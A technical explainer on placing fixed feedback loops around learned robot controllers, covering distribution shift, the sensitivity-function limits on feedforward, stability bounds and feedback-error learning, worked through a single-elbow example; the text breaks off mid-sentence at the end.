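# Fixed feedback loops around learned controllers: robustness outside the training data

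## What is a learned controller, and what does a fixed feedback loop add to it?

A controller is the part of a machine that continually adjusts its motors, valves or heaters. Engineers call the physical system it controls, such as a drone, robot arm or chemical reactor, the plant. Conventionally, they write the controller themselves, using equations for the plant or adjusting a few numbers while the machine runs. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that a computer has fitted to recorded data or improved by trial and error. When it turns measurements into commands, roboticists call it a policy.

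*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two uses of machine learning in control. It can supply a model of the plant, which engineers use to design a controller, or it can supply the controller itself. Either way, the result depends on the situations in the training data. Many engineers therefore keep a feedback loop around or beneath the learned part and expect it to correct that part's mistakes. They design this loop by conventional methods instead of training it.

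A single robot joint is enough to show how the pieces fit. Take an elbow that must follow a desired angle $q_d$, which changes over time. The forearm is a uniform bar half a metre long with a mass of 1.2 kg, and a motor at the elbow applies a torque $\tau$. The plant obeys

$$I\ddot q + b\dot q + G\cos q = \tau ,$$

where $q$ is the actual angle above the horizontal, dots mark rates of change, $I$ is the inertia (0.1 kg m²), $b$ is friction, and $G$ is the torque that gravity exerts on a level forearm (2.9 newton-metres).

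### Feedforward and feedback

A feedforward controller puts the desired angle, velocity and acceleration into the left-hand side of this equation to compute the torque that should produce them. The elbow follows the desired path if the three constants are right, the joint starts in the right place and nothing touches it. But the controller never checks the resulting motion, so if the friction value is wrong, the command stays the same even as the elbow drifts off the path.

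Feedback computes a torque from the measured error $e = q_d - q$. Its main advantages, according to the process control lecture slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, are that correction begins as soon as the variable leaves its set point, whatever the cause, and that the designer needs very little knowledge of the process. The drawback is that feedback does nothing until there is an error.

The usual feedback law, PID control, has a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

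$$\tau = K_p e + K_i\!\int\! e\,dt + K_d\dot e .$$

The proportional term acts like a spring, pulling the joint harder the further it is from the desired angle. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps pushing until a lasting error, such as sag under load, is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion. Robot joint controllers often leave out the integral term, which is called PD control.

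The constants $K_p$ and $K_d$ are the gains. *ZEST* (2026), a method for training athletic robot motions, treats each joint as a spring and damper with a chosen natural frequency $\omega_n$. It sets $K_p = I\omega_n^2$ and chooses $K_d$ to give just enough damping to prevent overshoot. For the elbow, a frequency of 20 radians per second gives $K_p = 40$ and $K_d = 4$. Without gravity, an elbow that starts 10° from its target would be within 0.2° of it after 0.3 seconds.

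That elbow is stable, meaning that a small push causes only a small deviation, which dies away. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a stricter property, exponential stability, which requires the effect of any disturbance to decay exponentially fast. Feedback can also destroy stability. If the measurement arrives late, the correction for a swing to the left reaches the motor when the arm is already swinging right, and adds to that swing. High gains make this worse, which is one reason *ZEST* keeps the natural frequency below the point where the loop becomes brittle on the real robot.

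### Fitting an inverse model

For the elbow, one line of physics gives the feedforward torque. Real machines have gear backlash, cable drag, air pressure and soft parts that nobody can write down so briefly, and there engineers fit an inverse model: a function that takes a desired motion and returns the command that should produce it. They run the machine, record its motion and the commands that caused it, and then swap the roles, with the motion as the network's input and the command as its output. For the elbow, training picks the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

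$$\sum_t \big(\tau_t - f_\theta(q_t,\dot q_t,\ddot q_t)\big)^2 .$$

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) uses a discrete-time version, in which the network receives two consecutive robot poses and predicts the action that led from one to the other. The training data come from a robot following random trajectories in its workspace. Another controller had to move the robot along those trajectories, so the data cover only the motions that controller produced.

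An inverse model may also read the machine's current state. In *Dynamic Properties and Motion Reproducibility of a Compact Pneumatically Actuated Humanoid* (2026), a PID controller moved an air-driven robot arm to collect the data. A network with 200 hidden units then learned to turn the current sensor readings and a desired angle slightly in the future into eight valve commands. This network is not pure feedforward, because its output depends on what the arm is doing. It is part of the feedback loop, so it can change whether the effect of a push dies away, whereas a bounded torque that ignores the measurements can only push the elbow off course, at least in a plant this simple.

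How much harm it can do depends on how sharply it reacts. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(a)-f(b)| \le L\,|a-b|$$

holds for every pair of inputs: a ceiling on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The elbow's spring term pulls back with 40 newton-metres per radian. Suppose a network reads the angle and adds a torque of its own. If that torque can grow by much more than 40 newton-metres per radian in the direction of the displacement, the network can overpower the spring and drive the joint away from its target. Ordinary training sets no such ceiling.

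### Four ways in which use departs from the training data

Writers on machine learning attribute most failures outside the training data to "distribution shift" or "out-of-distribution" inputs. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed definition of what makes data out-of-distribution. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) ask researchers in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* to name the part of the interaction that changed, because success under one change is no evidence of success under another. For a learned controller inside a fixed loop, four cases need separate treatment.

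The plant's dynamics can change, so that the same command in the same state has a different effect. Bolting a 0.4 kg tool to the tip of the forearm doubles the inertia and raises the gravity torque on the level arm from 2.9 to 4.9 newton-metres, but the fitted inverse model still supplies 2.9. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly wear out until a learned model of its dynamics becomes dangerously inaccurate. Himmel and colleagues point out that fouling, ageing equipment and redesign change chemical plants, so that years of stored data no longer describe them.

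A learned controller may also have to produce a motion that its training set lacks, even when the plant hasn't changed. *A Flow Matching Framework for Soft-Robot Inverse Dynamics* (2026) tests this on a simulated soft arm that traces a circle in ever shorter times, from 5.0 seconds down to 1.2. If the radius stays the same, the required acceleration grows about seventeenfold, and an inverse model takes acceleration as an input, directly or through successive positions. The tracking error at the fastest speed was about 5% of the arm's length, which the paper describes as a success.

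A third case requires no outside change. A policy that imitates an expert has learned from the states the expert visited. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a small mistake can carry the robot into a state the expert rarely entered, where the policy's next command is less reliable, and the errors compound. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distribution shift, because neither the plant nor the sensors have changed; they class unfamiliar states as a consequence of learning or of some other change. Their rule is sensible for finding causes, but we include the case here because a feedback loop responds to the plant's current state regardless of how the plant reached it.

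Finally, the sensors can produce unfamiliar or false data while the plant behaves normally. For example, the elbow's angle sensor may slip on its shaft and read 5° too high. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, includes 20 disturbances that occur mid-task, among them camera failures, faults in the stream of frames and loss of synchronisation.

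Sensor shifts can be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case in which a robot starts on the left 70% of the time with a working camera, and later starts on the left 30% of the time with one that mirrors the image. The camera reports "left" in 70% of starts both before and after the change, so only the robot's movements can reveal the fault. None of the studies they mapped tested a change in the sensors.

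### Four ways of joining the two parts

The simplest arrangement adds a learned command to a feedback command:

$$\tau = f_\theta(q_d,\dot q_d,\ddot q_d) + K_p e + K_d\dot e .$$

The inverse model supplies most of the torque, and the feedback adds a correction. When the tool is attached, the elbow sags, and the resulting error makes the spring term supply some of the missing 2 newton-metres. The remaining error depends on the gains. In the related computed-torque law, the feedback also depends on the model. In *Physics-Aware Sparse Learning and Selective Online Adaptation for Euler-Lagrange Robot Dynamics* (2026), the controller multiplies the feedback terms by a learned estimate of the inertia before adding the other learned torques. If that estimate is half the true value, the feedback is half as strong as intended, so the model's error also affects the feedback meant to correct it.

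The learned term can also be a correction trained by trial and error on top of a working controller. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), cautions that adding such a correction does not guarantee stability. A proof of stability needs stated limits on the size of the correction and stated assumptions about the plant.

In the next arrangement the learned block leaves the torque alone and alters the reference, the angle that the loop receives as its target:

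$$r = N_\theta(q_d, q), \qquad \tau = C(r - q),$$

where $C$ stands for the fixed feedback law. If the elbow habitually ends up 3° low, the block asks for 3° more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for Improved, Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Quadrotors*, trained such a block from ordinary flights of a small drone. They took the path that the drone had actually flown as the network's input and the reference that it had been chasing as the correct output. The reasoning is that, had the flown path been the desired one, the recorded reference would have been the right thing to ask for.

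They placed the network outside the feedback loop because, inside it, the network might respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs and destabilise the drone. The network still reads the drone's current state, which creates a second, outer loop. To keep the two loops from interfering, they ran the network at 7 updates a second and the controller beneath it at 70. *An Inversion-Based Learning Approach for Improving Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Robots* (2017) also places its learned blocks outside the feedback loop, where they adjust both the position and velocity references.

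Most learned policies for arms and legged robots work in a third way. The policy reads its observations $o$ and sends a target angle to a PD loop on each joint. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives the standard form, with the policy's output $\pi(o)$ added to a resting posture $q_0$:

$$\tau = K_p\big(q_0 + \pi(o) - q\big) - K_d\dot q .$$

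The loop runs much faster than the policy. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the policy sets new targets 50 times a second and the PD loop updates the torques 8,000 times a second, or 160 times per target. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) calls position controllers of this type the dominant interface for learned manipulation.

The policy often uses the position target to set a torque, so the target can differ from the angle at which the joint should settle. With $K_p = 40$ and no separate gravity term, a policy holding the forearm level has to send a target about 4° above level, because the PD loop produces the 2.9 newton-metres needed to hold it there only when the target and the actual angle differ. In simulation, Bronars and colleagues converted recorded torques into position targets for many different gains, and the replayed motions still succeeded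 more than 90% of the time with as few as 20 targets a second. They also trained a policy to hold a pose stiffly through a soft PD loop, by applying random forces during training and rewarding the policy for staying close to the pose. How firmly a robot resists a push therefore depends on the policy as much as on the gains. The PD loop's only reference is the target, so when somebody adds the tool, the loop cannot bring the elbow back to level unless the policy sends a higher target.

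The fourth arrangement leaves a trained policy as it is and corrects its commands on the way to the motor. A compensator holds a nominal model, meaning the plant as it was in training, and compares the model's prediction with what the plant does. For the elbow,

$$\hat d = I\ddot q + b\dot q + G\cos q - \tau_{\text{applied}}, \qquad \tau = \pi(o) - \hat d ,$$

where $\pi(o)$ is now a torque and $\hat d$ is an estimate of the unexplained torque. With the tool in place and the forearm held level, the estimate comes to minus 2 newton-metres and the compensator adds 2. (A working version filters the signals, because measured accelerations are noisy.) *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) states the aim: the real plant plus the compensator should behave like the plant of the training phase, where the policy is known to work.

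Control engineers call one large family of these estimators disturbance observers. *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends them from models written as equations to simulators and learned world models. *PACE* (2026), a method for legged robots, trains the policy with the observer already in the loop and gives it the observer's estimate as an extra input, rather than plugging in the observer afterwards.

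### Which shifts reach the loop as an error?

In all four arrangements the fixed part acts on a difference between two signals, but which signals it compares depends on the arrangement. An added feedback command uses the difference between the desired and measured angles. A fixed loop behind a reference-altering block or a policy uses the difference between the measured angle and the one the learned part commanded. A compensator uses the difference between the plant's behaviour and the nominal model's prediction. The tool on the forearm disturbs all of these differences. In a swing faster than any in the training set, the inverse model's torque is wrong and the elbow strays from the desired path. The first arrangement detects this error, but a compensator would not, because the plant responds to the wrong torque exactly as the nominal model predicts.

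A policy that has reached unfamiliar states may send its PD loop a poor target, and the loop will track that target accurately. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction for a robot handling a cup, where the controller can correct errors of tracking and contact but not a mistake about the task. The slipped angle sensor is worse, since a loop that relies on it will steer the elbow 5° wrong and measure no error. Whether the fixed loop helps therefore depends, for each arrangement and each kind of shift, on whether the loop measures the shift as an error and has a command that can correct it.

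## How much of a learned model's error can feedback remove?

With the 0.4 kg tool, the inverse model commands 2 newton-metres too little torque, so the elbow sags until the spring term supplies the rest. With $K_p = 40$ the sag is 2/40 = 0.05 radians, or about 3°, and doubling the gain would halve it. The feedback leaves the model's error unchanged but divides its effect by a number that depends on the gain. For a linear plant and a feedforward command, an exact formula gives that number at every frequency. If the learned part also reads the plant's state, the feedback may not reduce the error's effect at all.

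### The error that remains at each frequency

A plant is linear if doubling the command doubles the response and the responses to two commands add up. A sinusoidal command to such a plant eventually produces a sinusoidal motion of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. Engineers write both changes as one complex number per frequency. Call it $P$ for the plant, $F$ for the learned feedforward and $C$ for the feedback. With a reference $r$ and an output $y$,

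$$u = Fr + C(r-y), \qquad y = Pu .$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $e = r - y = r - PFr - PCe$ for the tracking error, and collecting the terms in $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1-PF}{1+PC}\,r .$$

*Should Model-Based Inverse Inputs Be Used as Feedforward Under Plant Uncertainty?* (Devasia, 2002) starts from the same formula and assumes that the loop is stable on the real plant as well as on the model. If the loop is unstable on the real plant, the motion never settles and the formula is meaningless.

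The learned part appears only in the numerator, and the feedback only in the denominator. If $F$ is the exact inverse of a model $P_0$, then $1-PF = (P_0-P)/P_0$, which is the model mismatch as a fraction of the model. $PC$ is the loop gain, and $S = 1/(1+PC)$ is the sensitivity function, the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges an error at each frequency. Lecture slides from Lund University divide the design work the same way, with feedback used for disturbances and changes in the process, and feedforward for the response to commands.

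If the mismatch is 40% and the loop gain is 9, then $S = 1/10$ and the elbow misses the reference by 4% of its amplitude. An integral term makes the loop gain grow without limit as the frequency approaches zero, so it removes a constant sag completely. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also recommend a high loop gain at low frequencies, because disturbances to the plant are typically concentrated there.

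In faster motions the plant lags behind its commands. If the lag reaches half a cycle while the loop gain is still 0.5, then $PC = -0.5$ and $S = 1/(1-0.5) = 2$. The correction then adds to the error, and the same 40% mismatch produces an 80% error. This can happen even in a well-tuned loop, because designers commonly accept a peak in $S$ between 1.3 and 2.

The table gives the tracking error as a share of the reference's amplitude.

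| Mismatch and sensitivity | Feedback only | Feedforward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, $S = 0.1$ | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 40%, $S = 2$ | 200% | 40% | 80% |
| 120%, $S = 0.1$ | 10% | 120% | 12% |

In the last row, the loop tracks better without the learned feedforward. Devasia proves that, for a plant with one command and one output, feedforward worsens tracking at a given frequency exactly when the model error is larger than the model itself, whatever the feedback controller. The controller doesn't matter because $S$ multiplies the tracking error both with and without feedforward, so it cancels when the two are compared. A strong loop keeps the added error from such a model small in absolute terms, but it can't make the model improve tracking.

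Removing a tool can be enough to reach the 100% limit. In fast motions, where inertia dominates, attaching the tool halves the elbow's response to a given torque. The mismatch is 50%, and the feedforward still helps. If the engineers had trained the inverse model with the tool attached and then removed it, the elbow would respond twice as strongly as the model predicts. The mismatch would be 100%, and the feedforward would no longer help. For errors in the plant's gain, Faanes and Skogestad (2003), in *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty*, give the general rule that feedforward from the reference helps as long as the true gain lies between zero and twice the modelled gain.

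Even a small timing error can push a model's mismatch past 100%, the point at which feedforward stops helping. If the model's only error is a delay of $\Delta$ seconds, its mismatch at frequency $\omega$ is $|1-e^{-j\omega\Delta}|$, which exceeds 100% above $\omega = \pi/(3\Delta)$ and reaches 200% at $\omega = \pi/\Delta$. With a delay error of 20 milliseconds, feedforward stops helping at about 8 cycles per second and does the most harm at 25. Faanes and Skogestad derive these limits for feedforward from a measured disturbance, and the same algebra applies to feedforward from a reference.

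The limit on model error is stricter for plants with several commands and outputs. For these, Devasia can guarantee a benefit only if the error is smaller than the model's size divided by its condition number, the ratio between the plant's strongest and weakest responses over all combinations of commands. If the strongest response is ten times the weakest, the error must be below 10% of the model's size instead of 100%. Devasia proposes inverting the model only at frequencies where its error is small enough and leaving the rest to feedback. Most plants have some frequencies, usually high ones, where the error is too large. Applying this method requires knowing the size of the error at each frequency, which a network's training loss doesn't provide.

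Even a perfect model may leave a mismatch, because some plants have unstable inverses. For such a plant, a bounded reference would require an ever-growing command. *Physics-guided gated recurrent units for inversion-based feedforward control* (2025) describes the usual solutions: approximating the unstable part or computing the command from future reference values. With either method, $F$ may still differ from $1/P$, and the feedback loop has to handle the resulting error.

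Faanes and Skogestad point out that feedforward does not affect the stability of a linear system. But a learned feedforward block with internal memory could still produce a command that grows without bound. *Physics-guided neural networks for feedforward control with input-to-state stability guarantees* (2023) addresses this danger with stability guarantees for the network alone.

### When the learned part reads the state

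When an inverse model reads the measured state, its error depends on where the plant is. The smallest example has a single state $x$:

$$\dot x = f(x) + u .$$

Here $f$ describes how the plant moves when nobody commands it. The controller has a learned estimate $\hat f$, subtracts it in the command, and adds a feedback term with gain $k$:

$$u = \dot r - \hat f(x) + k(r-x).$$

With $e = r - x$, the error obeys

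$$\dot e = -ke + \big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big).$$

If the estimate were exact, the bracket would be zero and every error would decay at the rate $k$. Suppose instead that the model error is at most $\delta$ when the plant is on its reference, and grows by at most $L$ for each unit of distance from it. Then $|\hat f(x) - f(x)| \le \delta + L|e|$. The size of the tracking error changes at a rate of at most

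$$-k|e| + \delta + L|e| = -(k-L)|e| + \delta ,$$

and for $k > L$ it follows that

$$|e(t)| \le e^{-(k-L)t}\,|e(0)| + \frac{\delta}{k-L}.$$

The first term is the effect of the starting point, which dies away. The remaining deviation is at most $\delta/(k-L)$. Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable when bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations and the effect of the starting point fades.

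With $k = 5$, $\delta = 1$ and $L = 3$, the tracking error eventually falls to 0.5 or less, and any excess shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$. If $L$ is 6 instead, no bound follows, because the model's error can push the state away with a strength of 6 per unit of tracking error, while the feedback pulls it back with a strength of only 5. In the worst case $\dot e = e + 1$, and a plant that starts exactly on its reference is 1.7 units away after one second and 19 after three. The model's error might instead push the state towards the reference and assist the feedback, but the size of $L$ does not guarantee this.

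A fixed model error $\delta$ shifts the point where the system settles, much as a weight stretches a spring until the forces balance. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the final error but does not change the rate of recovery. An error that grows with distance from the reference, with slope $L$, weakens the feedback's correction and can overcome it, as a sharply reacting network could on the elbow. With $L = 6$, lowering $\delta$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the model ten times as accurate near the reference, but in the worst case the error still runs away, about 2.3 seconds later.

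A steep slope in the model error is dangerous only if it continues over some distance. If the error is a fine ripple, $0.1\sin(60x)$, its slope reaches 6 but its size never exceeds 0.1. The bound therefore also holds with $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 0$, and the tracking error ends up below 0.02. The dangerous errors are those that keep growing as the state moves away, which can happen when the state passes the edge of the network's training data and the plant's behaviour keeps changing.

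The condition $k > L$ is a simple case of the small-gain condition, which compares the gains of any two blocks connected in a loop. A larger $k$ satisfies the condition for a larger $L$, but delay, sensor noise and motor limits restrict how large $k$ can be on a real machine.

### A bound that ends where the data end

Engineers can check a learned model only where they have data, so any bound on its error holds only in a particular region. Suppose the model error is at most 0.5 for every $x$ between −1 and 1, and we have no information about states outside that range. With $L = 0$ and $k = 5$, the formula gives a final error of at most 0.5/5 = 0.1.

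The error stays small if the state stays in the region, and the state stays in the region if the error stays small. A margin around the reference keeps this argument from being circular. Suppose the reference stays between −0.9 and 0.9, and the plant starts within 0.1 of it. To leave the region, the state would have to move more than 0.1 away from the reference. At a distance of exactly 0.1, the state is still inside the region, where the model error pushes outwards with at most 0.5 and the feedback pulls back with 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The distance therefore cannot grow beyond 0.1, and the state stays in the region. If the reference stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the plant can start up to 0.5 away.

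For a reference at 1.2 the argument provides nothing at all. If the loop did its job, the state would sit near 1.2, where nobody has measured the model's error. What happens there depends on the plant. Take $f(x) = 2x^3$, and a network that copies it perfectly up to $x = 1$ and stays level at 2 from there on, as a network with saturating units may do. With a reference of 0.9 this controller tracks without error. With a reference of 1.2 the state crosses 1 on its way up, and from then on

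$$\dot x = 2x^3 - 2 + 5(1.2-x),$$

which is positive for every $x$ above 1. The state passes 1.2 and accelerates away. At the edge of the region the plant's curve has a slope of 6 and the network's has none, so the mismatch grows faster than a gain of 5 can pull back. A gain of 20 would have stopped the state at about 1.34. And if the plant's own curve had also levelled off at 2, a gain of 5 would have tracked 1.2 perfectly. The data from inside the region are identical for both plants.

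### Two proofs from 2026

The command in these examples cancels the plant's nonlinear part and leaves a linear equation for the error. Feedback linearisation extends this idea to plants with many states. The designer looks for new coordinates that form a chain, in which each coordinate is the rate of change of the one before and the command acts only on the last. The controller then combines a cancelling command with a linear feedback law. Finding the coordinates or the cancelling terms by hand is often difficult, and two groups published ways to learn them in September 2026.

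Kallinikidis, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Learning of Feedback-Linearizing Representations*, assume that the plant's equations are known exactly and train networks to produce the coordinates. Imperfect coordinates have two effects. They add a disturbance of size at most $\bar d$, and they let up to a fraction $\bar\delta$ of the command leak into parts of the chain where it should have no influence. The feedback is itself part of the command, so this leak grows with the tracking error, much as $L|e|$ does in the one-state example. The theorem gives a radius $\rho$ within which the tracking error remains, and $\rho^2$ scales as

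$$\frac{\bar d^{\,2}+\bar\delta^{\,2}\bar V^2}{\lambda-\gamma^2\bar\delta^{\,2}} .$$

$\bar V$ is the largest command that the reference requires in the new coordinates, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants from the feedback design. As with $\delta/(k-L)$, the error has a finite bound only when the denominator is positive. A more vigorous reference increases $\bar V$ and therefore the bound.

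All of this holds on the training domain, so the theorem requires the plant to start within the radius $\rho$ of its reference and the reference to stay at least $\rho$ inside the domain's boundary. This is the margin argument in several dimensions. Kallinikidis and colleagues estimate $\bar d$ and $\bar\delta$ by sampling the domain densely and taking the largest values. Certified bounds for the points between the samples are future work.

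Their simulations also show that a low average error does not guarantee stability. One method trained a single network and differentiated it repeatedly to obtain the remaining coordinates, which magnifies any fine ripple in the network's output. The other trained a separate network for each coordinate. On ten artificial plants with four states each, the single network's coordinates deviated from linear behaviour by only 2.9% on average, against 0.035% for the separate networks. The single network's typical tracking error was 14% worse than with exact coordinates. Yet 29 of its 640 runs diverged, spread over half of the plants, while the separate networks had no failures. In about 11% of the sampled states, the single network's coordinates had folded over and no longer formed a valid map of the plant, which the theorem assumes. The feedback law tolerated the moderate errors but not the folds,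 which a low average error does not reveal. Every reference began inside the training domain and led to the origin, so these failures occurred even though no run was meant to go beyond the training data.

*Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung, 2026) uses networks to learn a plant's unknown equations from recorded motion. The paper's theorem is that bounded model errors on a closed, bounded operating domain lead to a bounded tracking error. The proof bounds the model errors using the fact that large networks can approximate any continuous function on that domain. It does not show that the state stays in the domain, so the conclusion needs an extra condition, such as the margin that Kallinikidis and colleagues impose.

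The paper's example, a simulated electric motor, probably satisfies such a condition. Its training data cover currents and speeds between −1 and 2. The reference speed rises smoothly to 1, and the motor's equations give a current of 1.1 for holding that speed, so both values lie well inside the training range. Lakshmi Priya P. K. and Schwung measured the residual model error along the controlled motion and found a maximum of about 1.04. With the feedback law's position-like gain of 15, a lasting residual of that size produces a speed error of about 0.07, which the added integral term can reduce further. But they measured the residual only on particular trajectories. A reference speed of 3 would take the motor out of the training range, where neither the measurement nor the theorem applies.

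### Errors on the states that the loop visits

A learned controller can have a small error on its training samples and still perform badly, because the closed loop chooses its own inputs. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, writes the learned function as the correct one plus an error $e_N(y)$, where $y$ is the measured output and $N$ the number of training samples. In discrete time the plant then obeys

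$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + B\,\Phi(y_t) + B\,e_N(y_t).$$

The error $e_N$ is a disturbance whose value depends on the plant's motion. Stability and accuracy therefore depend on $e_N$ over all the outputs the loop can reach.

A model's average error over the training set can understate its error where the plant operates. Suppose the samples in the one-state example are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model error averages 0.1 but is 0.5 near $x = 0.9$. If the controller holds the plant at 0.9, the model error stays at 0.5 and the tracking error settles near 0.1. This is five times the tracking error predicted from the average, even though the plant never leaves the training range.

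Fabiani also asks how strongly the loop's behaviour depends on the particular samples used to train the controller. Fabiani compares two controllers whose training sets differ in a single sample and treats the difference between their commands as a disturbance. The resulting bound is the product of one sample's effect on the learned function and the amount by which the closed loop amplifies that effect. A related property, incremental input-to-output stability, applies input-to-state stability to the difference between two runs. The outputs stay close if the inputs do, and the effect of different starting points fades.

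In a simulated test, a fixed linear feedback law stabilised a two-state plant, and a learned term imitated an expert's additional correction. Fabiani trained the term on $N$ samples, with $N$ between 25 and 1,000, then replaced one sample at a time and ran the controllers from before and after each replacement for 40 steps. The largest change in the learned term and the final distance between the two runs both fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$. The samples came evenly from a square of states, and the runs started inside that square. The mathematical guarantee also applies to new samples from the same source. Collecting more of these samples makes the controller less dependent on any single one, but it doesn't bound the error at states outside the square.

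## Does feedback make a learned inverse model reliable on movements it was not trained on?

When a controller adds an inverse model's command to a feedback command, the feedback loop reduces the effect of the model's error by a factor that engineers can calculate, but the error can be any size on a movement missing from the training data. Engineers can keep training the model while the machine runs, so that new movements become training data, or they can freeze the model and rely on the feedback.

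### Training on the feedback command

Training the inverse model requires the error in the command, in newton-metres, but sensors on a running machine measure how many degrees a joint is off its path, as Gomi and Kawato point out in *Neural Network Control for a Closed-Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning* (1993). Kawato, Furukawa and Suzuki had proposed a way around this in 1987, originally as a model of how the cerebellum learns voluntary movements. Their method, feedback-error learning, uses the output of the fixed feedback controller as the command error. The fixed controller also keeps the plant stable while the model is still poor.

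Suppose somebody has just bolted the 0.4 kg tool to the elbow's forearm, and the inverse model has one adjustable weight, its estimate $\hat G$ of the gravity torque. For a level target, one learning cycle goes like this:

1. The inverse model computes $\tau_n = \hat G\cos q_d$, which is 2.9 newton-metres.
2. The forearm has sagged by 0.05 radians, so the feedback controller, with $K_p = 40$, adds $\tau_{fb} = 2$ newton-metres.
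3. The motor applies the sum, 4.9 newton-metres.
4. The learning rule changes each weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{\partial \tau_n}{\partial w}\,\tau_{fb},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate $\hat G$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1.

In the next cycle, the feedback has to supply only 1.8 newton-metres. If the arm settles in each cycle, the sag is below 0.3° after 22 cycles.

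The method works because the motor applies the sum of the model's command and the feedback command, so the feedback supplies the torque that the motion required but the model left out. The feedback equals this missing torque exactly only if the model's input is the joint's actual motion, including its acceleration, and nothing else pushes the arm. Gomi and Kawato's first scheme uses the actual motion as input, and they add any external force to the training signal.

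What the model learns depends on which poses the arm visits during training. If the model is given a second weight, so that it computes $\hat a + \hat G\cos q_d$, and is trained only at the level target, both weights have the same influence on the torque there. Each therefore makes up half of the missing torque, and they end at $\hat a = 1$ and $\hat G = 3.9$. This training corrects the level pose but introduces an error in the upright pose, which was correct before. Gravity exerts no torque on the upright forearm, but the model now commands 1 newton-metre, so the arm leans about 1.6° off target.

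Gomi and Kawato's convergence analysis assumes randomly varying inputs, a very low learning rate, and a fixed controller that always keeps the plant in a bounded region. In one simulation, of an inverted pendulum, they gave the model the correct nonlinear functions, so it had to learn only three weights. The weights approached their true values under random forces, and the pendulum then responded correctly to a slow sinusoidal force. For a two-link arm, they used a general network with 13 hidden units. After 1,000 seconds of learning, the arm's responses were closer to ideal, but Gomi and Kawato claim only that the model was approximately correct in the part of the workspace the arm had explored.

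### Gains that let the learning converge

A fixed loop can be stable and still supply a misleading training signal. Measured accelerations are noisy, so a designer may prefer to use the desired acceleration in the command. The feedback command then no longer equals the model's error. For a joint with an inertia of 1, let $d$ be the torque that the model leaves out. The tracking error obeys

$$\ddot e + K_d\dot e + K_p e = d ,$$

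and the training signal is $K_d\dot e + K_p e$. The ratio of training signal to model error is therefore

$$H(s) = \frac{K_d s + K_p}{s^2 + K_d s + K_p},$$

where $s = j\omega$ for a sinusoidal error of frequency $\omega$. For slow errors $H$ is close to 1 and the feedback command is an accurate copy of the model's error. For faster ones the copy arrives late. If it lags by less than a quarter of a cycle, it has the right sign more often than not, and slow learning moves the weights towards their correct values. With a longer lag, the weights move away from them. The lag stays below a quarter of a cycle when the real part of $H$ is positive, and multiplying out gives

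$$\operatorname{Re}H(j\omega) = \frac{K_p^2 + (K_d^2 - K_p)\,\omega^2}{(K_p-\omega^2)^2 + K_d^2\omega^2}.$$

The denominator is always positive, and the numerator is positive at every frequency if $K_d^2 > K_p$. Nakanishi and Schaal (2004) derive this condition in *Feedback error learning and nonlinear adaptive control* for second-order plants with one command and one output. They show that it is sufficient for asymptotic stability, and both necessary and sufficient for asymptotic hyperstability, a stricter property they describe as a tracking error that stays bounded and converges to zero. They derive an additional condition for the feedforward form of the method.

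With gains $(K_p, K_d) = (100, 5)$, the squared derivative gain is 25, so the condition fails, and the real part turns negative above $100/\sqrt{75}$, or about 11.5 radians per second. With gains of (100, 12), the squared derivative gain is 144, so the condition holds. For an error at 20 radians per second, the real part is −0.20 with the first pair and +0.19 with the second.

Both loops are stable when the learning is off. An engineer could use the first pair to train a model on slow movements for hours without trouble. A sustained movement above about 1.8 cycles per second would then start to corrupt the weights, so a movement outside the range the model was trained on can damage a model that was accurate inside it.

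The condition holds when the derivative gain is more than half the value that just prevents overshoot, so a well-damped loop meets it easily. If the inertia $I$ is not 1, the condition becomes $K_d^2 > I K_p$. The elbow, with $K_p = 40$ and $K_d = 4$, satisfies it without the tool ($16 > 4$) and with it ($16 > 8$). A load of 1.2 kg at the tip would raise $I K_p$ to 16, and the condition would no longer hold.

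Delay makes the condition harder to meet. If the measured error arrives late, it belongs to an earlier command, and the learning rule would pair it with the wrong inputs. In *Stability of Feedback Error Learning Method for General Plants with Time Delay*, Miyamura and Kimura (2002) pair each late error with the network inputs from the time of that earlier command, which requires knowing the delay. The lag inside the feedback loop remains. Their proof covers linear plants and again requires a positive real part, now for the delayed loop. It also sets an upper limit on the learning rate that falls as the delay grows. In their simulation, with a delay of 50 time steps, the tracking error converged to zero once learning began.

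For the joint with an inertia of 1 and a delay of $T$ seconds, the real part has the sign of

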